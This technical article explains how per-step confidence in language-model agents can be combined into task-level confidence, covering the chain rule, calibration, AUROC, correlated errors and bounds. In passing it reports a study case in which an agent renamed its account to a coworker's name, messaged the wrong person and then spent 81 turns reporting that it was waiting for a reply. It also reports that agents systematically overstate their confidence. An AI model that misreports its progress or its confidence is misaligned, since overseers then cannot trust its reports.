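# Combining step-by-step uncertainty into confidence about a whole task in language-model agents

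## What is being combined, and into what?

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. A language-model agent is such a model placed in a loop with tools. At each step it can run a search, query a database or edit a file, then read the result and choose what to do next. Agents now make bookings and change records, so a wrong result can be harmful or hard to reverse, and people who rely on agents need some idea of how likely they are to be right. Researchers in uncertainty quantification try to estimate that probability, but they designed most of their methods for a single question and answer. Applied to an agent, these methods give a value for each step, and those values still have to be combined into one for the whole task.

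### The agent loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described the loop that many agents follow. At each turn the model reads its context, the record of everything so far. It then writes a thought, which is reasoning that changes nothing outside that record, and an action, such as a call to a search engine. The tool returns an observation, usually more text. The thought, action and observation are all added to the context before the next turn. In the paper's question-answering experiments, the agent could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer.

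A *step* is one turn of this loop: an action, any thought that precedes it, and the observation that comes back. The sequence of steps in one attempt at a task is a *trajectory*, or run, and the number of steps in it is the *horizon*, written T. Horizons have grown. Yao and colleagues stopped their agent after seven steps on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and only 0.84% of the correct runs used all seven. Runs on current agent benchmarks can easily pass a hundred steps (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*).

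Steps also differ in their consequences. Oh and colleagues sort an airline customer-service agent's actions by whether they bring in information. Looking up a reservation or asking the customer a question does, while cancelling a ticket brings in none and commits the agent to an outcome.

### A flight change in five steps

Suppose a traveller asks such an agent to move her to an earlier flight, and the agent takes five steps. The last column gives a made-up confidence c_t for each step t, meant as the probability that the step is right.

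| Step | Action | Observation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the booking | The reservation record | 0.95 |
| 2 | Read the fare rules | The conditions for changing this ticket | 0.90 |
| 3 | Search flights | A list of departures | 0.60 |
| 4 | Choose one | None; the choice only enters the context | 0.95 |
| 5 | Change the booking | A confirmation from the system | 0.95 |

The search is the weak point, perhaps because the traveller named a city with two airports and the agent had to guess which one she meant.

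She could estimate her confidence in the result from the five steps in several ways. The last step has 0.95, the average is 0.87, the lowest is 0.60, and the product is about 0.46. At most one of these can be the chance that she ends up on the right flight. Choosing among them requires facts that are not in the column, such as whether searching the wrong airport would ruin the choice that follows, or whether the agent would notice the mistake when it read the list.

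The phrase "the step is right" needs a definition. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that researchers usually judge a step by its local goal. A flight search, for example, is right if it returned the flights it should have. A step could instead be called right if the run can still succeed after it, but an observer can rarely tell that while the run is under way.

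### Where a step's number comes from

Some of the common sources need access to the model's token probabilities, and others work with nothing but its text.

The source that takes the least computation is the probability of the text the model has just written. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, but this product shrinks with length. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and fifty give 0.005, although the model was equally certain of each token. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) corrects for this by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens L. The resulting length-normalised log-probability, (1/L) Σ log P(token), is the same for both texts. *SAUP* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which weights steps by the agent's situation, computes this average over the thought and the action together.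 One weakness of the average is that every token counts equally. *MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the answer "Mars is known as the Red Planet", in which only the word "Mars" answers the question. A tool call has the same problem, since the flight number may be a few tokens in a long and predictable string.

Another approach is to sample several outputs from the same context and measure their entropy, which is zero when every sample agrees and rises as they diverge. Entropy measured on the raw text also rises when samples differ only in wording. Bakman and colleagues give the example of "Paris" and "It's Paris", which are the same answer. *Semantic entropy*, introduced by Kuhn and colleagues, addresses this by grouping samples by meaning first. If ten sampled searches all use the same airport and date, the entropy is 0; if six use one airport and four use another,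 it is 0.67 (with natural logarithms). Actions are harder to group than sentences. Lin and colleagues note that two different database queries can return the same result, while the same call can return something new once the environment has changed. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, roughly ten full generations for each estimate, and an agent would need an estimate at every step.

One can also ask the agent for its confidence. At each turn, Oh and colleagues prompt the agent for only a number between 0.0 and 1.0, the probability that its current action is correct. This works with any model that returns text and takes almost no extra compute. However, the numbers tend to be high and round, and Lin and colleagues report systematic overconfidence that can grow over a run of many steps. The wording of the prompt and the format of the reply also affect how reliable the numbers are.

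The last source is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and its proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and took the probability of "(A)" from the token distribution, which they called P(True). With no worked examples in the prompt, the values were mostly near 0.5 and matched the real success rate poorly; twenty examples improved the match. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it assessed one of them also helped, though less for code and long mathematical solutions than for short answers. This method may therefore help agents less, since their steps often look more like code than short answers.

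All of these numbers come from the agent's own output, but Oh and colleagues treat each step as containing both an uncertain action and an uncertain observation. For example, the airline's record may be out of date, or the traveller may have given the wrong date. Oh and colleagues tested whether the agent's model could stand in for the source of the observations, using τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which another language model plays the customer. The agent's model gave the customer's messages markedly different probabilities from those given by the model that wrote them. So the 0.95 for finding the booking covers the agent's lookup, but not the accuracy of the record.

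### Probabilities and ranking scores

A probability should match a frequency, so among many steps given a 0.60 probability of being right, about 60 in 100 should be right. An *uncertainty score* only ranks runs by risk, with a higher score meaning a riskier run. Entropy is one such score. It can exceed 1, and an entropy of 0.67 does not correspond to any particular chance of failure. Someone with time to check ten runs out of a hundred can use the scores to choose which ten, but not to estimate how many of those will be wrong.

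A value between 0 and 1 need not be a probability in this sense either. Exponentiating the length-normalised log-probability of the text above gives 0.9, but Bakman and colleagues state that such normalised values do not form a probability distribution. More fundamentally, the value measures how readily the model writes those words, while the traveller cares whether they are correct. If six flights suit her equally well, a sampled choice among them has high entropy but carries no risk. Oh and colleagues list as an open problem that nobody can tell from the number alone whether an agent lacks knowledge or has several good options.

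With labelled past runs, one can convert a step's score into a probability that the step is right. If past steps with scores around 0.3 were right 70% of the time, for example, a new score of 0.3 is read as 0.7. Platt scaling, isotonic regression and temperature scaling are the standard methods, and they fit curves of different shapes. Lin and colleagues caution that, for agents, the curve holds only for data like those used to fit it, and that late steps in a run may look quite unlike early ones.

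A formula that multiplies its inputs needs them to be probabilities. If they are scores, the output may still rank runs from safer to riskier, but it is not a *trajectory confidence*, an estimate of the probability that the whole task succeeds.

### Calibration, expected calibration error and AUROC

A set of confidences is *calibrated* when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If an agent assigns a confidence of 0.8 to each of a hundred steps and eighty of them are right, it is calibrated at 0.8. If only sixty are right, it is overconfident.

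*Expected calibration error* condenses this into one number. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the fraction correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If five steps have confidence 0.9 and four are right, while another five have confidence 0.6 and two are right, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, and the error is 0.15. Both gaps are overconfidence, but the measure ignores the sign and would also give 0.15 for underconfidence of the same size. The result also depends on the choice of bins. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, and Lin and colleagues warn that a different number or type of bin can change which method scores best.

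A monitor can be well calibrated without distinguishing successes from failures. If seven runs in ten succeed, a monitor that outputs 0.7 for every run has no calibration error but is useless for finding the three failures. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. For example, if two successes have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures have 0.7 and 0.3, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. The constant monitor scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Dividing every confidence by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged but ruin the calibration, so a score can have a high AUROC without being a probability.

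Oh and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on the retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench and averaged three signals over each run: token log-probability, token entropy and stated confidence. The AUROC for predicting the outcome was modest, ranging from 0.47 to 0.69. This was a pilot with one attempt at each of 114 tasks per domain. In one of the four settings the agent succeeded 96.5% of the time, so the AUROC there depends on about four failures. The results are weak evidence about which signal is best, but they give little reason to expect a method built for single answers to work on whole tasks without changes.

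Step confidences are harder to check than these run-level values, because someone must label each step as right or wrong. Only 4 of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed have labels for every turn.

### Why the last step's confidence is not enough

A simple way to avoid combining uncertainty across steps is to score only the final answer. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the danger with a user whose security camera has filmed a neighbour entering her garage without permission. She asks an agent whether she can use the footage in court. The agent searches for surveillance law, finds a definition that concerns intelligence and crime prevention, and concludes that the footage qualifies as evidence. It never looks at privacy law or the rules on admissibility. This is an illustration, not a measurement, but it shows how final-answer scoring can fail. The conclusion follows easily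 from what the search returned, so confidence computed at the final step can be high. The error comes from what the search left out, and nothing in the context shows that anything is missing.

The flight change can go wrong in the same way. The 0.95 at step 5 is the confidence that the agent correctly changes the booking to the flight it has chosen. If the search covered the wrong airport, the agent can make that change perfectly and the traveller will still have the wrong ticket. If we instead asked the agent at that point whether the *whole task* had succeeded, it could use the entire record as evidence, and its answer would be a trajectory confidence.

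Another objection to a final-step score is that it is "diagnostically too late", as Lin and colleagues put it, because the booking has already changed by then. A low value at step 3 comes while the agent can still ask which airport the traveller meant. If she answers, the doubt behind the 0.60 is gone, and a method that still counts it against the run will be too pessimistic. Oh and colleagues find this fault in most existing ways of combining step values, which let uncertainty build up from step to step without accounting for what the agent learns by asking.

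## When is it right to multiply step confidences?

For the flight change, the product of the five confidences is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.463. This *product rule* is appealing because the traveller needs the right reservation, the right fare rules and the right search, and one mistake seems enough to spoil the result. The product falls quickly as steps are added. At a confidence of 0.95 per step, it is 0.60 after 10 steps, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. Even at 0.99 per step, it falls below one half at step 69, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calculates. That paper treats the curve only as a baseline. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, likewise treats independent errors as a useful null model that nobody has confirmed as a law. Whether such low numbers are right depends on what the multiplied values mean and whether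 the task fails whenever a step does.

### The product that is always exact

Multiplication does not in itself require independent steps. The probability that steps 1 and 2 are both right is the probability that step 1 is right, times the probability that step 2 is right *given that step 1 was*. A third step adds a factor for the probability that it is right given that the first two were. Carrying this on to the last step T gives the chain rule:

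Pr(every step is right) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

Here q_t is the *conditional success probability*, the chance that step t succeeds given that all earlier steps did. Lin and colleagues point out that the formula is exact however strongly the steps affect one another. Actuaries use the same arithmetic to find the chance that a newborn reaches 80. For each year of age, they take the chance that someone alive at the start of the year survives it, then multiply these chances together. The quantity 1 − q_t is the *hazard* at step t, which corresponds to a death rate.

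Among past runs whose first two steps were right, the fraction that also got the third right estimates q₃. The fraction of all runs that got the third step right, including runs that had already gone wrong, estimates the *marginal success probability* p₃. The agent's own confidence c₃ is the number it reports for that step in one particular run.

### Three products from the same two steps

Suppose a task has two steps, and half of all requests are simple and half are awkward. Each step is right with probability 0.9 on a simple request and 0.5 on an awkward one, and the two steps are independent within each kind of request. Both steps are then right in 81% of simple runs and 25% of awkward ones, or 53% of all runs.

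| Value | Step 1 | Step 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, p_t | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Conditional, q_t | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Reported c_t on a simple request | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Reported c_t on an awkward request | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The conditional probability of success at step 2 is higher than the marginal one because a first step without errors makes it more likely that the request was simple. Multiplying the marginal probabilities ignores this, so the result is too low.

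The table shows the confidences reported by an agent that can tell simple requests from awkward ones. Its products, 0.81 and 0.25, are correct for the two kinds of run and more useful than the overall 0.53. An agent that could not tell the requests apart might report 0.70 every time. It would also be calibrated, since 70% of its steps are right, but its product would be 0.49 for every run. Step-level calibration does not distinguish these agents. Lin and colleagues explain that it only makes the average of c_t equal to p_t, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

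All three products are equal if q_t equals p_t at every step and the agent reports that same number in every run. If the steps are independent, q_t always equals p_t. When the products differ, the size of the difference depends on how strongly the errors correlate and how overconfident the agent is.

In the flight change, the 0.95 for choosing a flight was the agent's confidence given the list of departures in front of it. If the agent takes the list at face value, its confidence is close to q₄, which is what the chain rule needs. Suppose instead that it accounted for its doubt about the airport. If no choice can be right after a wrong search, its honest confidence in the choice would be about 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, which is close to p₄. Multiplying 0.60 by 0.57 would then count the doubt about the search twice. An agent that accounts for its earlier doubt would therefore get a worse product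 than one that ignores it, unless the prompt told it to assume that every earlier step was right.

### Does the task succeed exactly when every step does?

The chain rule gives the probability that every step is right. This is a trajectory confidence only if the task succeeds exactly when every step is right. Lin and colleagues call this assumption *absorbing failure*, meaning that no later step can repair a failed one.

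A task can fail even when every step the agent took was right, because the agent may have skipped a necessary step. For example, one agent judged garage footage without looking up privacy law, though it made no mistake in what it did look up. Multiplying the confidences of the recorded steps doesn't account for the chance that a step is missing.

One way to avoid this is to multiply confidences in the conditions for success instead of confidences in the steps. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, start from the claim that the agent accomplished its task. A language model splits this into smaller claims that are each necessary and together sufficient, finds evidence for each in the finished run, and gives each a confidence. The method multiplies these confidences. King and colleagues prove that the product is exact if the claims' probabilities are correct,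 the claims together are equivalent to success, and they are independent of one another given the run. In one example, an agent enrolled an employee in health insurance. The claims about the main objective, such as that the agent had created the case and notified the employee, had confidences of 0.93 to 0.96, and their product was 0.71. Claims about data integrity and company policy lowered the final figure to 0.58.

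The equivalence is hard to achieve in practice. King and colleagues had three language models check a sample of these decompositions. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of office software tasks, the judges found only 42% to 64% of the claims written by Qwen-3.8 27B necessary, depending on the judge. An unnecessary claim can only lower the product. Even so, the product's expected calibration error on that benchmark was 0.13, against 0.49 when the same model stated its confidence in the whole run. This may be because surplus claims pull the product down and offset the model's overconfidence in each claim, which pushes it up. If so, the method may not be as well calibrated with a less overconfident model.

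The assumption also fails when a step goes wrong but the task succeeds anyway. Whether such a step counts as failed depends on how one labels steps.

### Two ways to label a step

Most researchers judge a step by its local goal, which an observer can often do right away. But local labels do not *compose*, meaning that knowing all of them is not enough to tell whether the task succeeded. Suppose the traveller's fare allows changes but not refunds, and the agent cancels her old ticket before booking the new one. The cancellation works as intended, so the step is locally right, but no later step can exchange the cancelled ticket for a seat on the earlier flight.

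The alternative, which Lin and colleagues call the survival convention, labels a step 1 if the task could still be completed after it. The cancellation gets a 0 and a harmless mistyped query gets a 1. These labels compose by definition, because a task that can no longer be completed stays that way, and the last label is the outcome of the task.

Whether a run can still succeed is hidden during the run, so it has to be estimated, for instance by restarting the agent many times from the same point and counting how often it succeeds. This requires an environment that can be reset, which may be impossible once the agent has, for example, cancelled a real airline ticket. The approach is also somewhat circular. Lin and colleagues note that estimating whether a run can still succeed is itself the problem of trajectory confidence, so multiplying step confidences no longer builds a hard estimate out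 of easy ones.

Different ways of labeling steps can blame different parts of a run for its failure. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to get the address of a code repository from a coworker, Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Each of those turns met the local goal of checking for an answer, and each would probably also pass the survival test, since the agent could have written to the right person at any point. The survival convention would thus place the failure at the end of the run, long after the mistakes that caused it.

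*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) argues that the correctness of a single step is ill-defined for agents, because long tasks usually have several valid paths. Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. Each step's label is the outcome of the run, so nobody has to judge steps individually. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, training reduced expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12.

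When an agent reports at each step how likely the whole task is to succeed, its confidences should not be multiplied, because each one already covers the whole trajectory. If it reports 0.8 at each of five steps, its estimate for the task is 0.8, but the product is 0.33. Some prompts don't make clear whether they ask about the step or the task, so anyone multiplying the answers should first determine which question the agent was answering.

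### Errors that the agent repairs

Suppose an agent must perform 20 operations and gets each one wrong 10% of the time. Multiplying the success rates gives a 0.9²⁰ = 0.12 chance of completing the task. If the agent notices and repairs 80% of its errors before they do any harm, though, only 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of operations cause the task to fail, and its chance of success is 0.98²⁰ = 0.67. The first estimate is too low by a factor of more than five because it counts every error as a failure of the task.

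The 80% is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it:

| Share of errors repaired | Fatal rate per operation | Chance that 20 operations succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.12 |
| 19% | 8.1% | 0.18 |
| 57% | 4.3% | 0.42 |
| 80% | 2% | 0.67 |

The two middle rows use measured rates. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B later recovered from about 19% of its erroneous steps on multi-turn tool-use tasks, as judged by another language model. Wang and colleagues cite a figure of 57% for how often the coding agent SWE-agent, using GPT-4, eventually made a successful edit after a failed first attempt. Qwen3-8B is small and GPT-4 is old, so newer agents may do better. However, in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), language-model judges found that 69.5% of runs with a mistake never recovered to solve the task. This rate is per run rather than per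 error, so it doesn't fit directly into the table, but it suggests that 80% is optimistic as a general assumption.

Repair rates also depend on whether the error is visible. *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a survival game, found that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after long trial and error, but had much more trouble with forgotten details when no error message prompted them. Using a single repair rate for all errors leaves out this difference and assumes that repair is immediate. Since an error may last several steps and affect other steps before the agent fixes it, a model with states, such as a Markov chain, is needed.

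Retries also distort a product taken over every step. Wang and colleagues observe that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty steps, so a run's length depends partly on its errors. Multiplying a confidence of 0.9 over all eighty steps gives about 0.0002. If a step is known to have failed and gets a confidence of 0, the product stays at 0 even after a successful retry. The calculation that gave 0.67 avoids both problems because it has one factor per operation, the probability that the agent *eventually* gets that operation right.

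### Evidence that arrives later

If each step's confidence is fixed when the agent takes that step, the product cannot reflect what the agent learns later, such as the traveller's answer about the airport.

Suppose that the agent, after its search, reads the airport back to the traveller and asks whether it is the right one. Say that she answers yes 98% of the time when it is right, and 10% of the time when it is wrong because she is skimming. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the search was right after a yes:

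(0.60 × 0.98) / (0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.10) = 0.94

If she says yes, replacing the search's 0.60 with 0.94 raises the product for the whole task from 0.46 to 0.72. If she says no, the probability that the search was right falls to 0.03 and the product to 0.02, unless the agent searches again. The original 0.46 is the average of 0.72 and 0.02, weighted by how often each answer comes, so it was a reasonable forecast before she replied but is wrong once she has. Keeping the 0.60 also makes an agent that checks its work look riskier than one that doesn't, because the question counts as another step. If the agent is 0.95 confident in asking it, the product falls from 0.46 to 0.44.

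Updating the confidence in each step separately and then multiplying can give the wrong answer. Suppose a coding agent has made five independent edits, each right with probability 0.9, and a test fails exactly when at least one of them is wrong. Before the test, the probability that all five are right is 0.59. If the test fails, that probability is 0. But each edit is still right with probability 0.76, because the error could be in another edit, and multiplying the five updated values gives 0.25. The failed test has made the edits dependent on one another, so one has to update the belief about all of them together.

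The method of King and colleagues scores its claims after the run has ended, so it can use later evidence. In their example, a coding agent fixes a loop that skipped an element. The agent later runs the function and gets the expected output, which supports the claim that the loop is now correct. Several steps in which it gives up on running the project's test suite count as missing verification. The method still depends on finding the relevant evidence. In one successful run, the agent tried to open a support case with a status that the system did not allow, then corrected the status after the system rejected it. The model gathering evidence recorded the rejection but not the correction, so the claim about complying with policy received 0.10 and the confidence in the whole run fell to 0.08.

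The record of a failed run often contains evidence against the error. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, an observation or message contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The study included no successful runs, so it cannot show how often such contradictions also occur in runs that end well, and that rate is needed before a monitor can treat a contradiction as a warning. Still, the mistakes entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, which leaves a long stretch in which a monitor could revise its estimate.

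### Unreliable tool results

A step can also go wrong after the agent has done its part, because the tool returns something false. Lin and colleagues stress that recalibrating the model cannot fix this, since the error does not come from the model. The chain rule can accommodate it if one splits each step in two: the agent takes the right action, and the tool then returns a true result. Each step contributes

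Pr(action right, given a clean run so far) × Pr(result true, given a right action and a clean run so far)

If the airline's system returns accurate data 97% of the time and the three lookups in the flight change fail independently, the 0.463 becomes 0.463 × 0.97³ = 0.42. If all three lookups read the same database, which is either entirely current or entirely out of date, then an accurate first result means the other two are accurate as well. Only one factor of 0.97 applies, and the result is 0.45. The extra factor is appropriate only if the step confidences don't already account for errors in the tool's data. Otherwise, it counts the same risk twice.

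The agent's chance of noticing a bad result matters as much as the tool's error rate. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers injected faults into an agent's tools. The agents reported the problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 59% when it returned a believable but false value. Suppose a tool fails on 5% of calls and the agent repairs every fault it reports, which is a generous assumption. If the failures are explicit errors, 0.45% of calls leave an unrepaired fault, and the probability that 20 calls leave none is 0.91. If the failures are believable false values, about 2% of calls leave an unrepaired fault, and the probability falls to 0.66.

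## What do correlated errors and overconfidence do to the product?

The chain rule is exact when each factor is the conditional success probability q_t. In practice, people multiply the agent's reported confidences c_t. The product is usually too low if these confidences don't reflect how errors cluster in certain runs, and too high if the agent is overconfident.

### Calibrated steps without a calibrated product

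Lin and colleagues prove that the product of step confidences can be miscalibrated even when each step's confidence is calibrated. Suppose a task has two steps and succeeds only if both are right. One flip of a hidden fair coin decides the outcome of both steps, and the agent reports a confidence of 1/2 at each. If the same side of the coin makes both steps right, the task succeeds half the time, but the product of the confidences is 1/4.

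Agent A gets both steps right if a coin lands heads and both wrong if it lands tails. It reports a confidence of 1/2 in each step, which is calibrated because each step is right half the time. The product of these confidences is 1/4, but the task succeeds with probability 1/2.

Agent B gets step 1 right on heads and step 2 right on tails. Each step is again right half the time, so the confidences are calibrated and the product is 1/4. But agent B never gets both steps right, so its chance of success is 0.

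The example is a problem for any formula that uses only the reported confidences, such as a product, an average or a minimum. The two agents report identical confidences, so any such formula must give them the same estimate.

Both agents ignore what happened at step 1. If agent A could see that its first step had worked, it should report 1 for the second, and the product would be 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. Agent B should report 0 in the same situation. These values are the conditional probabilities q₂, which step-level calibration does not require the agents to report.

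Lin and colleagues point out that agent B stops being a counterexample under the survival convention, which labels a step 1 if the task could still succeed after it. Agent B's task can never succeed, so its first step always gets a 0 and a confidence of 1/2 is no longer calibrated. Agent A is still a counterexample, however, so the convention does not remove the problem, as they conclude it does. Agent A's survival labels are both 1 on heads and both 0 on tails, so 1/2 is still calibrated at each step and the product is still 1/4. In general, the last survival label is the outcome of the task, so its marginal probability is already the chance of success. Multiplying it by the earlier marginals can lower it but never raise it.

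### Correlation between two steps

For two steps, the chance that both are right depends on the marginal success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and on ρ, the correlation between the two outcomes:

Pr(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Each square root is the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong outcome, so the added term is the covariance of the two steps. If each step is right 90% of the time, each standard deviation is 0.3. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both are right is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.855, compared with 0.81 under independence.

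Positive correlation raises the chance that both steps are right because more of the errors fall in the same runs. In 1,000 runs, each step is wrong 100 times. If the errors are independent, both steps are wrong in 10 runs, so 190 runs contain an error. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 55 runs, so only 145 runs contain an error.

If the correlation between steps is negative, the product is too high. This could happen when an agent has a fixed budget of tool calls and careful work at one step leaves too few for another. The effect is small for two reliable steps. If each is right 90% of the time, at most 20% of runs can contain an error, so both are right at least 80% of the time. The product, 0.81, can therefore be at most 0.01 too high, whereas positive correlation can make it up to 0.09 too low.

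Positive correlation hurts when the second step is a backup for the first. Suppose an agent looks up a fare in two databases, each wrong in 10% of runs, and needs only one of them to be right. Both are wrong in 1% of runs if the errors are independent, but in 5.5% if their correlation is 0.5. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, prove that the effect of correlation reverses in this way for systems of several agents. When parts are positively dependent, multiplying reliabilities gives a cautious estimate if every part must work, but gives too much credit to a backup that tends to fail with the original.

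### Bounds that hold for any dependence

Someone who knows the marginal probabilities but nothing about the correlations can still bound the chance that all T steps are right:

max(0, p₁ + … + p_T − (T − 1)) ≤ Pr(every step is right) ≤ the smallest p_t

These bounds go back to George Boole in 1854 and Maurice Fréchet in 1935, and *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Frechet Bounds* (2025) was partly inspired by their use in assessing software reliability. The upper bound holds because all the steps in a run cannot be right more often than the least reliable step is. The lower bound holds because the share of runs with at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the steps' error rates.

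If we read the five confidences in the flight change as marginal probabilities, the error rates are 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05. These add up to 0.65, so the chance that every step is right is at least 0.35, which is the true value if no run contains two errors. The chance is at most 0.60, the confidence in the search, which is the true value if the other steps go wrong only when the search does. The product, 0.46, lies between these bounds, but the marginals alone give no reason to prefer it to other values in that range.

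The lower bound quickly becomes useless as steps are added. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that it is zero whenever the average success rate over T steps is 1 − 1/T or less, as with four steps at 0.75. If each step is right 95% of the time, the lower bound reaches zero at 20 steps, and the chance of success could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.95.

Measuring more combinations of stages narrows the range of possible success rates for the whole pipeline. Bhardwaj and colleagues search over every pattern of dependence that fits the measured success rates and take the lowest resulting chance of success. For a pipeline with four stages, the rates for single stages and pairs guaranteed a chance of at least 0.25. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this minimum to 0.41. The method is useful when nobody has run the whole pipeline on the same tasks. If someone has, they can count how often it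 succeeded.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a lower bound on the probability that all stages succeed, without assuming independence. If each stage succeeds with at least some minimum probability from *every* state in which the earlier stages were right, the bound is the product of those minimums. For five stages with a minimum of 0.98 each, it is 0.98⁵ = 0.904. An average success rate on separate test inputs cannot serve as this minimum, because the earlier stages may leave the agent in states unlike those inputs.

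### The exact error for any number of steps

Lin and colleagues also give an exact formula for the difference between the true chance that every step is right and the product of the marginals. It uses four quantities, shown here with their values for the two steps, each with a 0.9 chance of being right and a correlation of 0.5 between them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
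| p_k | Marginal probability that step k is right | p₁ = p₂ = 0.90 |
| q_k | Probability that step k is right, given that all earlier steps were | q₂ = 0.95 |
| R_k | Probability that steps 1 to k are all right | R₁ = 0.90, R₂ = 0.855 |
| ρ_k | *Prefix coupling*: the correlation between success at step k and a clean prefix before it | ρ₂ = 0.5 |

With R for the probability that all T steps are right, their Proposition 2 states:

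R − p₁p₂…p_T = Σ (for k = 2 to T) of R_{k−1} × (q_k − p_k) × (p_{k+1} × … × p_T)

For the last step, the final bracket is empty and counts as 1. The formula comes from replacing marginal probabilities with conditional ones, one step at a time. With three steps, the product of the marginals is p₁p₂p₃. Nothing comes before the first step, so q₁ equals p₁. Replacing p₂ with q₂ changes the product by q₁(q₂ − p₂)p₃, and replacing p₃ with q₃ then changes it by q₁q₂(q₃ − p₃). The result is q₁q₂q₃, which is the true value by the chain rule, so the two changes add up to the difference between the true value and the product of the marginals.

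If having a clean prefix makes each step more likely to succeed, every term is positive and the product is too low.

The gap between q_k and p_k follows from the definition of covariance. Step k is right after a clean prefix with probability R_{k−1}q_k. If the two events were independent, that probability would be R_{k−1}p_k. Their covariance is the difference, R_{k−1}(q_k − p_k). A covariance also equals the correlation times the two standard deviations, so

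R_{k−1}(q_k − p_k) = ρ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) √(R_{k−1}(1 − R_{k−1}))

Dividing both sides by R_{k−1} gives

q_k − p_k = ρ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) √((1 − R_{k−1}) / R_{k−1})

This requires that clean prefixes sometimes occur, because otherwise q_k is undefined. In the two-step example, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.3 × √(0.1/0.9) = 0.05, so q₂ is 0.95 and the chance that both steps are right is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, as before.

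The last square root grows as clean prefixes become rarer. It is 0.33 when 90% of runs are clean, 1 when half are, and 3 when only 10% are. The same coupling therefore produces a wider gap between q_k and p_k late in a run. Lin and colleagues also bound the total error by the sum of the absolute gaps |q_k − p_k|, but this bound becomes too loose to be useful over long runs for the same reason.

### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

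The prefix coupling ρ_k relates step k to the event that *all* the earlier steps were right. Beyond two steps, pairwise correlations between steps don't determine it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with two three-step processes. In both, each step is right 60% of the time, and both steps in any pair are right 46.5% of the time. But all three steps are right in 39.2% of runs of the first process and 33.0% of runs of the second. The prefix coupling at the third step, computed from these rates, is 0.46 in the first and 0.21 in the second. A standard model of correlated failures, fitted to the rates for single steps and pairs, would give 39.2% for both processes, and more data on single steps and pairs would not reveal the error for the second.

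The product can be too high even when every pair of steps is positively correlated. Suppose each step is again right 60% of the time, but each pair is right together in 37% of runs, slightly more than the 36% expected under independence. All three steps could then be right in as few as 14% of runs, which is below the product of 21.6%. This happens if 69% of runs have exactly one error, 17% have three, and none has two. The pattern is contrived, but it shows that checking whether the product is too low requires comparing each step with all the earlier steps together, not just with each one separately.

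### Tasks of mixed difficulty

As with the simple and awkward requests, steps can be correlated just because some tasks are harder than others. The effect on the product is much larger over many steps. Suppose the steps within each task are independent, and each step is right with probability 0.99 on half of an agent's tasks and 0.91 on the other half. The marginal probability of being right is then 0.95 at every step.

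| Steps | Chance of success, easy task | Chance of success, hard task | Average over tasks | Product of marginals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

At 50 steps the product is too low by a factor of four, even though the correlation between any two steps is only 0.034. An analyst who checked pairs of steps might well dismiss a correlation that small.

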